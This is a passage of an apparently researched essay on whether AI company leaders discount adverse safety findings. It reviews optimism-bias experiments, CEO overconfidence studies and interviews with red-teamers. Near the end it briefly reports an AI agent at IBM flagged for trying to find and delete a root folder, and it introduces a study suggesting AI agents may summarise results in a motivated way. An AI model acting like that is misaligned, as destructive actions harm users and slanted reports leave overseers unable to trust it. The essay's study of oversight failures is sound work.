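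The method can also mislabel the news. For example, a person might put their own risk of robbery at 10% and the average at 40%, then learn that the average is really 30%. This is good news, and they should lower their own estimate to about 7%. But the original design would count it as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%, and would record the lower estimate as a change in the wrong direction.

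Shah and colleagues ran five experiments and analysed them with several techniques, each of which they considered flawed. They found no evidence of optimistic updating, in which people respond more to good news than to bad, and with pleasant events they found the reverse. They concluded that nobody had yet designed a robust test.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the problem with two beliefs is real but makes little difference in practice. Two earlier studies had asked participants to estimate both the average risk and their own. Few trials were mislabelled, and the asymmetry remained after the researchers corrected for them. The false bias disappears when the ratio of own odds to average odds is 1, and in data from 32 people that ratio averaged 1.12. These participants also departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good news.

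That answer is good but incomplete because, as Garrett and Sharot acknowledge, the average ratio can be above 1 even when people rate their own risk below other people's on average. The case-by-case comparison with Bayes' rule is therefore stronger evidence than the average. Another research group that recorded both kinds of estimate also found that people changed their estimates less, and less accurately, after bad news.

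In their own criticism, Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who gave random first estimates and then moved a random distance toward the true rate, so that no preference for good news was possible. When most of the events were rare, all 1,000 simulations showed a significant bias, because a random first estimate was usually too high and left more room to move down. When the true rates were spread evenly around the middle of the scale, only about 5% did, roughly what chance would produce. For pleasant events, the false bias ran in the opposite direction, which Garrett and Sharot argue explains the reverse pattern Shah and colleagues found. Serious AI accidents are also rare, so an experiment on AI leaders could have the same problem.

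They then repeated the experiment with more evenly spread everyday events and found a preference for good news about both pleasant and unpleasant ones. But *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* found this preference only for unpleasant events in its healthy group. These participants changed their estimates for unpleasant events by 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad, and their estimates for pleasant events by 7.8 points after either.

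In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) instead used events that were neither good nor bad. Across four experiments with 500 people in total, they reported that participants changed their estimates more when they learned an event was less likely than they had thought than when they learned it was more likely. Wishful thinking cannot explain this difference, because nobody wishes for or fears such events. If the finding is right, the same tendency could explain some of the apparent optimism about unpleasant events.

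Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tried to reproduce this result with 100 people and events such as buying laundry detergent, and found no difference between upward and downward changes. They also wrote that none of Burton and colleagues' other analyses showed the bias. Their own table is less clear. With all 500 people pooled, one measure gives a p-value of 0.001, which means a difference this large would be very unlikely if there were no real one. Three others give 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Garrett and Sharot also have a long-standing interest in the effect that Burton and colleagues questioned, and did not register their study in advance.

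The life-event experiments are therefore weak evidence for how much people discount bad news, although people may still discount it. The IQ experiment is more convincing because the researchers set the reliability of each message and could calculate the correct response. Researchers agree more about conservatism, the tendency to under-react to new information. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* also questioned much of the evidence for optimism bias but found that conservatism was widespread.

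### News about oneself and news about the world

Even if asymmetric updating is real, it may not apply to every kind of bad news. When Mobius and colleagues repeated their experiment with students estimating the performance of a "robot" instead of their own, the students' responses were much closer to Bayes' rule. The later journal version of *Managing Self-Confidence* also reports that both biases were much weaker when the students' self-image was not involved. Eil and Rao found no effect of good or bad news in their neutral comparison.

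This could mean that people protect their opinion of themselves, or that they favour pleasant news in general. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) tested the second possibility by asking more than 1,500 participants to judge news about matters that people care about but that don't reflect their own ability, such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. The participants showed no tendency to trust the good news more, and the estimate was precise enough that a small sample probably doesn't explain the result.

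A financial stake alone doesn't seem to make people weigh good and bad news differently. *Belief updating* gave participants known starting probabilities between one-sixth and five-sixths, and compared those who stood to earn more from one outcome with those who had no such stake. It found no asymmetry on average.

Another economist compared how people respond to news about their own performance, news about their earnings and neutral news. Participants gave slightly more weight to bad news than to good in all three settings, so even news about oneself doesn't reliably produce a bias toward good news. Mobius and colleagues also mention a 78-person experiment in which Grossman and Owens found no biased updating when participants judged their absolute performance rather than their rank.

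A chief executive who sees the model as proof of their own judgement may take an adverse result personally, while another may see it as a fact about a piece of software. The experiments suggest that pride in the model is more likely than general hope about the future to make a leader discount the result. Nobody has tested this in an AI company, though, and it would be difficult to separate the effect of a leader's pride from that of the financial cost of a delay.

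### Whether optimists discount bad news more

Most of these experiments test whether people in general favour good news. To link the effect to disposition, researchers need to show that it is stronger in people who are more optimistic or more drawn to rewards.

Sharot and colleagues gave participants a standard optimism questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, and compared the 11 people who scored above the group's average with the other eight. In one region at the front of the brain, activity tracked how much worse the news was than expected, and this tracking was weaker in the more optimistic group. Across all participants, those with weaker tracking also tended to show a larger difference between how much they updated their beliefs on good news and on bad news.

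This is suggestive, but it links optimism to behaviour only indirectly. The main article does not report that people with higher questionnaire scores changed their estimates less after bad news. Nineteen participants are also very few for comparing personalities, and all were young adults. The less optimistic group's average score was 11.75, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the study compared optimists with people whose expectations were fairly neutral.

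Unlike the healthy participants described above, people with depression changed their estimates by similar amounts after good news (10.5 points) and bad news (11.3 points) about unpleasant events. *Negative Mood and Optimism Bias* reports that university students favoured good news after being put in a neutral mood, but not after being put in a sad one. These findings make a link between optimism and how people take in bad news more plausible, but depression involves much more than low optimism, and a sad mood is temporary.

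Circumstances may also matter. eLife's *Positive outlooks* describes experiments in France with 93 adults during the COVID-19 pandemic and 60 before or after it. Participants strongly favoured good news before and after the pandemic, but this tendency faded during it. If the same is true of executives, a leader who has just dealt with a serious incident may take the next adverse result more seriously than their disposition would suggest.

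Students whose IQ scores were in the top half were just as conservative and asymmetric as those in the bottom half. Men and women did not differ significantly in asymmetry either, though women were more conservative and more likely to avoid feedback.

The link with approach motivation is even less certain, because these experiments were not designed to measure it.

### Power and unwelcome advice

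Executives also have power that most experimental participants lack. Anderson and Galinsky found that people who felt powerful judged risks more optimistically and took bigger ones, but they did not test how those people revised an estimate after a warning. Experiments on how people use advice come closer to testing that.

In a typical advice experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees someone else's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight they give the advice is the change in their estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a leader thinks there is a 10% chance of harm, hears 40% from an adviser and settles on 16%, they have moved 6 points out of 30, which is a weight of 0.2.

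*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments. People who felt more powerful made less use of advice. Those with little or ordinary power listened more to experts than to novices, while those who felt very powerful discounted both. Feelings of competitiveness and confidence helped explain the difference. Powerful participants again gave more weight to experts than to novices when the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative toward their advisers.

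*The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports a similar pattern in four studies. In one, working professionals rated their own power, and their co-workers rated how well they took advice. More powerful people took less advice, and greater confidence partly explained why. In the last experiment, powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers. The workplace survey suggests that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, though it cannot show that power caused the behaviour.

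If power makes leaders give a careful red-team report no more weight than an amateur's opinion, the report will influence them too little even if they aren't optimists. If they also ignore experts' reassurances, the cause is more likely to be overconfidence in their own first estimate, whether high or low, than asymmetric updating. Such overconfidence could lead a pessimistic chief executive to hold back a safe model and an optimistic one to release a dangerous model.

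The stakes are also lower in experiments. A participant who ignores advice on an estimation task may lose a small bonus, while an executive who ignores advice may face a disaster or lose their job. High stakes could make the executive listen more carefully, but could also increase the feelings of rivalry that Tost and colleagues found.

### Managers who keep a failing product

Marketing researchers have studied a decision closer to a product release. They give managers a case about a new product, show them that it is doing badly and ask whether the company should continue with it. The managers have relevant experience, but no real product is at stake.

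*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) found that managers often continued with a failing product when the evidence favoured stopping. The researchers tried several ways to reduce this tendency. The only ones that helped were committing in advance to a fixed stopping rule and giving the decision to someone new.

The managers might understand the bad news but persist because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. An outsider with no mistake to admit should then make a better decision. But the managers might instead still believe that the product will succeed, and an outsider who has accepted the same hopeful forecasts could then go wrong in the same way.

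Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) concluded in *Stuck in the Past* that an important reason managers persisted with failing products was that they did not revise their initial positive view enough when bad results arrived. This happened even when the managers were not responsible for the original launch. A new decision-maker may therefore help only if the company does not first pass on its old expectations.

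A manager who gives bad news too little weight can keep a product they should drop, even if pride plays no part. Suppose a manager starts with an 80% expectation of success, or odds of 4:1. Early sales are then poor, a result four times as probable for a failing product as for a successful one. The manager should now put the chance of success at 50%, but one who gives the sales figures half their proper weight will put it at 67%. If continuing is worthwhile only above 60%, that manager will wrongly keep the product.

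The most relevant finding for AI companies is that experienced managers can under-react to bad results about a product. This supports general conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, more than a special role for optimism, because the main contrast was between old beliefs and new evidence rather than between optimistic and cautious personalities. These managers were also deciding whether to stop spending money. An AI leader decides whether to expose other people to a possible danger, and might find that more serious, particularly if the harm could not be undone.

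### When a lucky escape looks like a success

A safety test may show that a model can do something dangerous, and the company may then release it without an accident. Whether the absence of an accident is reassuring depends on how often an unsafe model would be expected to cause harm in the same period.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied events that avoided failure partly through luck. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and others that it had narrowly escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager of the near-miss much like the manager of the successful mission, even though the decisions in the story had left the mission exposed, and gave the manager of the failed mission significantly different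 ratings.

The researchers then tested whether near-misses affected people's own decisions. In one task, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who learned about earlier near-misses were more willing to take the risk. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think the probability of failure had fallen. People may accept more danger after a near-miss even if their numerical estimate stays the same, so the effect would be hard to detect from estimates alone.

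This study is more relevant to AI companies than experiments with students alone because it included participants at NASA, where accidents can be catastrophic. Many of them presumably also knew more about technical risk than the average undergraduate. But they were judging or playing through invented missions, so they did not face real consequences.

A quiet period after an AI release should somewhat lower a leader's estimate that the model is unsafe. Suppose the risk-accepting leader in the earlier example releases a model after estimating a 0.31 probability that it is unsafe. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of causing visible harm within six months, and a safe one has none, six quiet months should lower the estimate to 0.26. That is still above the careful leader's cutoff of 0.20. A leader who treats those months as proof that the warning was wrong is lowering the estimate far too much.

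## Company records of how chief executives respond to warnings and manage safety

Chief executives' decisions have real consequences, unlike those made in these experiments. Listed companies publish many of the results, including earnings forecasts, spending and debts, and regulators keep records of injured workers and recalled products. Researchers have compared this evidence with signs of each chief executive's disposition. But they can't see what an executive believed when bad news arrived, so they have to infer it from what the company did next.

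### Whether chief executives are unusually optimistic

Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), in *Managerial attitudes and corporate actions*, gave senior executives psychological tests and found that chief executives were significantly more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than the general public. These traits were also associated with differences in companies' financial policies. About 80% of American chief executives scored as "very optimistic", compared with 65% of chief financial officers, according to a news release from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

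The optimists may be right, since someone who has risen to the top of a company has good reason to expect things to go well, and a test of general expectations cannot show whether those expectations are accurate. The executives who agreed to take the tests may also differ from those who refused. Harvey pointed out that chief executives vary considerably, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

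Accuracy is easier to check when executives forecast the stock market. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 such forecasts from finance executives in quarterly surveys over ten years. They asked for a range that would contain the next year's return 80% of the time, according to *Research*, another release from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. The ranges contained the return barely more than a third of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the right value, the ranges were only about a third as wide as they should have been.

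The executives were also far too certain about the returns on their own companies' projects. Those who were most overconfident about the stock market invested and borrowed more aggressively.

The error is excessive certainty rather than optimism, since a finance chief who gives a narrow range around a gloomy forecast also makes it. The 13,300 forecasts cover only about 40 overlapping one-year periods of returns, so one crash could prove hundreds of executives wrong at once. Still, finance executives learn every year how the market did, while AI leaders may never learn how dangerous a model was, so there is little reason to expect AI leaders to judge their own certainty better.

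### What unexercised options and press articles measure

Most studies of overconfident chief executives rely on the two indirect measures described earlier, unexercised stock options and press descriptions. A chief executive's salary, reputation and shares already depend on one company, so a cautious person would cash in profitable options and invest the money elsewhere. The option measure therefore treats waiting to do so as a sign of overconfidence.

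Executives may delay cashing in their stock-based pay for reasons other than overconfidence, as Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) point out in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* An executive may want to postpone a tax bill, may have offset the risk with another investment, or may know that the shares are undervalued. Some boards also forbid executives to cash in.

Kaplan and colleagues used interviews by ghSMART, a consulting firm that assesses candidates for senior jobs, to find out what kind of person holds on to stock options. Its interviewers spent about four hours with each of more than 2,600 candidates, asked about their lives from childhood onward and graded them on 30 characteristics. Sixty-seven later became chief executives of public companies. Nine of these kept an option into its final year even though it was at least 40% in profit.

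The interviewers had given these nine lower grades than the other 58 for listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill, organisation and several other qualities. One would expect overconfident people to listen poorly and resist criticism, and both traits would matter a great deal when a leader reads an adverse result. But earlier psychological research also led Kaplan and colleagues to expect overconfident people to be calm under pressure and quick to act, and the nine had lower grades for both. The researchers interpret the nine's lower grades on most qualities as lower general ability.

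These findings support the option measure only weakly, because nine executives are very few and the interviewers never graded overconfidence itself. Low ability could also explain the findings, since a less able executive may misjudge when to cash in options. However, the nine executives' companies tied their investment more closely to available cash, a pattern that earlier researchers had linked to overconfidence. This pattern remained after Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for differences in ability.

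The option-holding measure probably reflects optimism or an inflated view of one's ability rather than excessive certainty. Chief executives who forecast earnings that proved too high had many of the same low grades as the nine who held on to options. Chief executives who forecast a single figure instead of a range, which may be a sign of excessive certainty, did not show this pattern.

The share of chief executives classified as overconfident depends heavily on the cutoff researchers use. Kaplan and colleagues' rule identified 13%. *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting* (2016) used options and press coverage to study 3,300 chief executives and classified between 36% and 51% as overconfident each year, according to the University of Iowa. The option rule that Schumacher and colleagues used requires a larger profit but does not require the executive to wait until the final year. It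 applies to 64% of their annual observations, which is too many for it to single out extreme personalities.

A more serious problem is that the two measures barely agree. Their correlation in Schumacher and colleagues' data is 0.11, so they share only about 1% of their variation. The study's yes-or-no measure lowers the correlation somewhat, but two good measures of the same disposition should agree much better.

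The press measure is at least consistent. For the 33 chief executives who had led two companies in Schumacher and colleagues' sample, scores from the two jobs had a correlation of 0.77. The measure therefore seems to capture something about the person, or at least about a public image that follows the person from job to job. Two assistants also read the articles about 50 chief executives and rated the executives' overconfidence. The assistants' average ratings closely matched the word counts, though they agreed only modestly with each other.

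### Forecasts after an error

After a company forecasts its earnings, its reported results soon show the chief executive and the public how far off the forecast was. *Making the same mistake all over again* (Chen, Crossland and Luo, 2015) used these forecast errors to test whether overconfident chief executives learn less from their mistakes.

Researchers followed more than 300 chief executives over 15 years and measured their overconfidence in three ways, using press coverage, stock options and recent successes. The more overconfident the chief executive, the less the company's forecasts improved after an error. In the INSEAD Knowledge article *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?*, one of the researchers calls the difference significant but doesn't give its size.

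The effect's strength depended on whether the earlier forecast had been too high or too low, how far ahead it looked and how much discretion the managers had. It was stronger for forecasts made long before the end of the financial year. The researchers think this is because a long gap leaves more outside events to blame. An AI leader has a similar excuse if red-teamers tested a version of the model that engineers have since changed.

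This study comes closest of all the company evidence to showing how leaders respond to a warning, because the same person receives a correction and then makes the same kind of judgement again. The comparison may be slightly unfair, however, because less overconfident chief executives were more likely to stop issuing forecasts after a large error, so those who continued may have been the ones best able to improve. If executives who hold on to options are also less able, as Kaplan and colleagues found, some may have learned slowly without dismissing the correction. A chief executive can also publish a high forecast to please investors while privately expecting less.

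INSEAD Knowledge extends the finding to accidents, predicting that overconfident chief executives will react more slowly to a disaster and blame it on bad luck, outsiders or a few "bad apples" among the staff. That is plausible, but the researchers tested only earnings forecasts. Executives can see within months whether a forecast was right, while AI leaders usually can't check their judgments that quickly.

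### Risk-taking after disappointing results

Schumacher and colleagues asked what overconfident chief executives do when their company misses a financial target. Their model treats performance as a sum:

performance = the executive's ability + outside factors

Outside factors include customer demand and competition. The executive sees only the total, so anyone who overrates their own ability will misjudge the rest. After a result, the executive revises their estimate of the outside factors:

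new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × (result − believed ability)

Here γ is the weight on the old estimate. In the researchers' example, γ is 5/7, so every executive gives the new data a weight of 2/7.

Suppose the company's target score is 6 and two executives expect outside factors to contribute 6. The accurate executive knows that their own ability adds nothing, while the overconfident one believes that it adds 2. The company then scores 0. The accurate executive lowers their estimate of outside factors to 4.29 and expects a score of 4.29 next time. The overconfident executive concludes that outside factors must have subtracted 2 and lowers their estimate to 3.71. They then add 2 for ability and expect a score of 5.71.

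| Result | The accurate executive then expects | The overconfident executive then expects |
|---|---|---|
| On target | 6.00 | 7.43 |
| 3 below target | 5.14 | 6.57 |
| 6 below target | 4.29 | 5.71 |

After the score of 0, the overconfident executive cut their forecast by 2.29, from 8 to 5.71, while the accurate executive cut theirs by 1.71, from 6 to 4.29. The overconfident executive remains more hopeful only because they started higher, like the initially hopeful AI leader in the earlier example. They also become too gloomy about outside conditions, because they have no other way to explain the shortfall. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that overconfident executives blame outside forces for their errors.

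Each executive in the model then chooses between a risky strategy and a safe one to get the best chance of reaching the target. An executive who expects to miss it should gamble, because only an unusually good outcome will be enough, while one who expects to reach it should play safe. So after a score 3 below target, the accurate executive gambles and the overconfident one plays safe. With these numbers, the overconfident executive expects to miss the target only after a result more than 5 below it.

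The model thus predicts that overconfident chief executives will increase risk less after bad results, contrary to their usual image as gamblers. To test this, Schumacher and colleagues used 5,482 annual observations of 824 American manufacturers (847 in their abstract) from 1992 to 2014. They measured overconfidence in a chief executive's first three years and the company's behaviour in later years. Each company's target combined its own past return on assets (profit divided by assets) with the typical return in its industry. They measured risk-taking by combining capital spending and long-term debt, each relative to sales.

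The predicted pattern appeared with both measures of overconfidence, but it was small. A one-standard-deviation change in the interaction between poor results and overconfidence was associated with a fall in risk-taking of 0.046 standard deviations with the option measure and 0.028 with the press measure.

In their option estimates, when a company's return on assets fell 10 percentage points short of its target, risk-taking rose by about 0.02 standard deviations under chief executives classified as overconfident and by about 0.12 under the others. Even the larger response was small, and the difference of 0.10 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19.

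After good results, overconfident chief executives took less risk than others, as the model predicts. In the option analysis, however, the other chief executives took more risk after good results, although the model predicts that they would take less.

The model predicts that the effect of overconfidence after bad results will reverse when a company is near bankruptcy. In the model, most executives then stop chasing the target and try to keep the company alive, but overconfident ones think bankruptcy is further off and keep taking risks. Schumacher and colleagues report support for this prediction, but the evidence is weak. They had only 326 observations of companies near bankruptcy, and neither measure of overconfidence had a clear effect among them (p = 0.36 and 0.67). They write that the effect changes sign, but both printed estimates have the same sign as in the main analysis. Their support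 comes from a separate test, which found that the effect of overconfidence differed between companies near bankruptcy and the rest.

Companies led by women reacted more strongly to bad results than those led by men. Earlier research had found that women were less confident in their abilities than men, so this fits the explanation that confidence in one's own ability, rather than general optimism, affects how chief executives respond. But it does so only if male and female chief executives are equally able and don't differ in other ways that affect their responses.

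An overconfident leader of an AI company who responds weakly to a warning would probably stick to the plan and launch the model on time. A manufacturer that sticks to its plan borrows and builds less than a worried competitor, so the same belief that things are on track could reduce financial risk at the manufacturer while increasing the danger to the public at the AI company.

The study also provides only indirect evidence about interpretation. Schumacher and colleagues inferred how executives read company results from the companies' spending and borrowing. A company might leave both unchanged because lenders refused to help, other managers objected or the chief executive had found a cheaper remedy.

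### Workplace injuries and car recalls

Records of physical harm are a closer comparison for unsafe AI than records of manufacturers' borrowing. When a manufacturer borrows too much, its investors and lenders bear most of the loss, but an unsafe AI model could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

In *Better safe than sorry*, Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024) studied the promotion and prevention focus of chief executives at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They used injury data for 2002 to 2011 from the federal workplace safety agency. Companies with prevention-focused chief executives had fewer injuries than those with promotion-focused ones. The researchers attribute the difference to promotion-focused leaders imposing aggressive workloads.

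Prevention focus made less difference after financial analysts downgraded a company. Qian and colleagues argue that the chief executive then concentrated on not failing shareholders. A prevention-focused leader may therefore worry most about financial loss. A strongly prevention-focused leader of an AI company might likewise become less careful about safety when investors lose patience.

Promotion focus was more strongly linked to injuries when business conditions left plenty of room to grow. The AI industry is growing exceptionally fast, so promotion focus may do more harm there than usual.

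These findings are about safety in a company's ordinary work and don't show how anyone responded to a warning. A chief executive might reduce injuries by buying better equipment or cutting overtime before anyone reports a problem. Employers also keep the injury records, which would understate the benefit of a prevention-focused leader if the company recorded injuries more carefully, and overstate it if pressure to look safe led to underreporting.

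Car recalls seem to measure more directly how a company responds to bad news about a product. In his doctoral dissertation, *Eagerness vs. Vigilance*, Greenbaum (2015) studied 16 carmakers in the American market between 1996 and 2010. He measured each chief executive's promotion and prevention focus by applying Gamache and colleagues' word lists to shareholder letters.

One extra prevention word per hundred words was associated with about 22% fewer recalls of cars from the following model year and about 36% fewer new models. Some of the fall in recalls could therefore have come from launching fewer new models, which are likely to have more undiscovered faults than existing ones. One extra promotion word per hundred was associated with about 19% more new models.

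The timing is puzzling because carmakers take years to develop a car. The outlook a chief executive expresses in one letter cannot have shaped much of a design that reached customers a year later. Greenbaum suggests that the chief executive may influence the final approval and late details such as interior materials and navigation systems. If he is right, recalls depend partly on a final approval that resembles the decision to release an AI system.

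A low number of recalls can mean that a company builds safer cars or that it is slower to recall faulty ones. Suppose one company sells cars with 10 faults and issues recalls for 8 of them, while another sells cars with 16 faults and issues recalls for 6. The second company has fewer recalls but leaves 10 faults unaddressed, compared with 2 at the first. A prevention-focused chief executive might reduce the number of recalls by building better cars, but also increase it by ordering a recall as soon as a fault appears.

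Greenbaum counted recalls by the model year of the car instead of the year of the recall. This ties the count more closely to how the company built its cars, but a later chief executive may have decided whether to recall them. Greenbaum also pooled recalls prompted by the manufacturer, customers' complaints and government testing, although the government's database distinguishes them. Recalls that began with the manufacturer would be better evidence of readiness to act, and the time between the first internal report of a fault and the recall would be better still.

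Published adverse evaluation results are also hard to interpret, because an AI company that reports many of them may have a dangerous model or unusually thorough testers.

Greenbaum's measure of disposition is also unstable. When a company kept the same chief executive, the share of promotion words in its letter changed by an average of 34% from one year to the next, and the share of prevention words by 61%. In years when a new chief executive arrived, the changes averaged 45% and 102%. The letters seem to reflect the chief executive who writes them, but much of the variation must have other causes. A chief executive may write "loss" simply because the company made one. Greenbaum fairly describes the support for his hypotheses as limited.

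### The case for optimistic executives

A board that refused to appoint optimists might lose valuable leaders. Schumacher and colleagues cite earlier studies that link overconfident chief executives with more innovation. One reason, according to INSEAD Knowledge, is that they may persevere with a product or strategy that fails at first. Managers in the marketing experiments described earlier also persevered with a failing product, but wrongly. When bad results arrive, nobody knows whether the product will eventually work, and perseverance helps only if it does.

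Optimism may also make people work harder. Gilles Hilary, who co-wrote a working paper on the benefits of managerial optimism, compared two chief executives in an example reported by Georgetown's McDonough School of Business. A realistic one expects a result of 5 and gets 5, while an over-optimistic one expects 7, works harder and gets 6. The paper found that upbeat managers with solid results behind them set higher goals and achieve them, according to strategy+business' *How a CEO's High-Octane Optimism Can Fuel Success*.

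In Hilary's example, the optimist's company performs better, but the optimist's forecast is less accurate. Performance matters more while an AI company is building and repairing a model, but the forecast matters more when its leader decides whether to release it. A leader who believes that a model's safety has reached 7 when it has reached only 6 may launch too early. An optimist could therefore be well suited to running the engineering but poorly suited to giving final approval. Hilary also advises executives to review their assumptions critically and seek outside feedback, which suggests that he sees this danger too.

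Promotion focus may also help a company. Gamache and colleagues cite surveys of entrepreneurs in which promotion focus was associated with better business performance and prevention focus with worse, depending on how fast conditions were changing. AI companies operate in a fast-changing industry, so their boards may have commercial reasons to prefer promotion focus, which Qian and colleagues link to more injuries.

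In *Half full or half empty*, Papenhausen combined surveys with data from a strategy simulation game and found that more optimistic managers recognised more problems and did more to solve them. Their companies nevertheless performed worse, which he had not expected. Perhaps optimists find it easier to admit a problem because they expect to solve it. If so, an optimistic AI leader might readily accept an adverse result but still release the model, believing that engineers could fix the problem afterwards. A game is only limited evidence for this.

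The benefits of overconfidence may also depend on how much trouble a company is in. Kowalzick (2023), in *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits*, explains that an overconfident chief executive might rescue a company in crisis with a bold plan that reassures investors and staff, or harm it by ignoring opposition to the current strategy. The outcome probably depends on whether the critics are right.

The evidence for optimism in business is therefore reasonable, but it applies less well to catastrophic risk. Investors can back many innovative companies and let a few large successes pay for the failures. The public cannot offset a catastrophe this way, and a company's later successes would not compensate the victims.

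### Other explanations for these patterns

None of these researchers could assign chief executives to companies at random. Struggling companies tend to look for a charismatic saviour, as INSEAD Knowledge notes, and such people are more likely to be overconfident. An overconfident chief executive may then appear to have caused problems that existed before they arrived. Success can also make a chief executive confident, so researchers who credit confidence for good results may have cause and effect reversed.

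To deal with this, Schumacher and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between companies. They also controlled for conditions when the chief executive took the job, including the company's size and recent performance, and their main results held. These methods cannot remove the effects of unmeasured factors that change over time, such as a new competitor or a board that has become more ambitious.

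Ability is especially hard to rule out because the evidence about it conflicts. Kaplan and colleagues found that executives who held on to options scored lower on general ability in interviews. Schumacher and colleagues estimated ability from how well executives used their companies' resources, and found slightly higher ability among those the option measure identified. The studies used different option rules and different measures of ability, so each finding could be right for its own sample. Pay and time in the job may also affect both an executive's options and the company's decisions.

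Chief executives rarely decide alone. *Top management team optimism and its influence on firms' financing* reports that only 36% to 47% of chief executives consider themselves the dominant decision-maker on financing and investment, and finds that the top team's collective attitude drives financial policy. In an AI company, a cautious safety officer or finance chief could restrain an optimistic chief executive, or a team of optimists could overrule a cautious one, and a study that measured only the chief executive would miss these effects.

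Schumacher and colleagues suggest studying companies whose chief executive leaves unexpectedly because of death or illness. The board does not choose when this happens, so if the company then responds differently to similar bad results, that is better evidence that the chief executive made a difference. But the board still chooses the successor, and may pick someone to suit the company's new circumstances.

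## How findings change before they reach the top

A chief executive who weighs test results properly can still make a bad decision if colleagues soften the results before they reach the top. Testers choose what to try and write up part of what they find. Managers condense the write-up for a committee, and someone then presents the conclusion to the executives. Most of these people have some idea what the leader hopes to hear.

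Small changes to a finding add up, even when nobody tells an outright lie. Suppose an adverse result with a likelihood ratio of 4 passes through three people, each of whom makes it sound a fifth weaker on a log scale. When it reaches the top, the ratio is 4 to the power 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 2. The careful leader in the earlier example would then release the model, just as the discounting leader did.

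Staff can also withhold a result completely. If managers pass on only half of a test's flags, the leader learns no more than they would from the narrower test described earlier, which raises half as many flags. Hearing of no flags should then reassure the leader much less than a clean test result would, but few leaders know how often their staff withhold results.

### What testers try

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. They worked for technology companies, universities, outsourcing firms or government projects. Red-teaming often took place just before a finished product's public release, when a serious finding is most likely to delay the launch.

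One interviewee at a large social media platform worked on an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. His team of four divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed only those keywords. A team like this would probably miss any harm that was not on the list, so it could truthfully report that it had found few problems. Whoever writes such a list limits what executives can learn, even if no one suppresses any findings.

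Another interviewee, at an outsourcing firm, described more direct interference. His team generated false reports of weather disasters and made them entertaining. Leaders first thought the material might promote the product on social media, but eventually became furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said, referring to the people who defend the system. This is the study's clearest case of leaders' preferences cutting a test short, but it is one man's recollection, and the leaders may have had other reasons.

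In several organisations, the same people both attacked the system and suggested repairs. That may get faults fixed sooner, but a tester who has just helped fix a fault might report only that the system now works. Executives would then not learn how easily it had failed.

Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and five were university researchers. Large AI developers with permanent safety teams may test earlier and more widely.

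### What they write down

Testers and developers usually find more problems than they can pursue. For *The Perils of Agency*, 35 developers of AI agents at IBM each ranked five risks, drawn at random from those the developer considered relevant to their product. They prioritized risks to the product and the business over wider harms, such as job losses and threats to users' privacy.

Developers were more willing to act on a risk if it threatened the agent's performance, its popularity with users or a client's needs. They were more hesitant if fixing it would delay the schedule, make the product less valuable or fall outside their job. The study describes this as an implicit model of business success. A leader who often talks about growth could therefore influence which risks developers pursue without telling them to ignore any.

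Developers who want executives to notice a problem have a reason to describe it in commercial terms. This is easy for some findings, such as when a cybersecurity team at IBM flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level directory of a computer's files. Any client would want to know about that. It is harder when a model works perfectly for its customers but could help a stranger hurt somebody else. An executive who reads only about threats to the product may think the model is safer than its testers believe it is.

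Commercial priorities do not always work against safety, since the IBM developers also gave more attention to risks that could cause failures in live products. But they all worked for one company, on business tools such as customer-support agents. Staff who test whether a new model can help with biological weapons might rank risks differently.

### What a summary leaves out

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply lessons from earlier technological disasters to AI. They argue that organisations often underestimate risk because each team knows only part of it, or because pride or incentives lead people to conceal it. They also say that habits that precede disasters, including constant rush, weak internal controls and cultures of "no bad news", are widespread in information technology.

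One error they describe could easily slip into a summary. Engineers often multiply the probabilities that individual parts will fail, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. Suppose a model has three safeguards and each fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, only 1 attack in 1,000 will get through all three. If the same attacks defeat every safeguard, 1 in 10 will. An executive summary may include the "1 in 1,000" figure but leave out the assumption that the failures are independent.

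A company can use the list of bad habits to check itself, but the list is weaker as evidence that those habits cause disasters. Kroll and colleagues start from disasters, so they cannot show how many organisations had the same habits and avoided disaster. Their claim about information technology is also an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

### When an AI agent writes the summary

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that an AI agent would summarise results more neutrally than a manager, even though it has no job to lose. Yang gave four agents the same numbers with different descriptions, in 1,800 runs covering medicine, elections and military forecasts.

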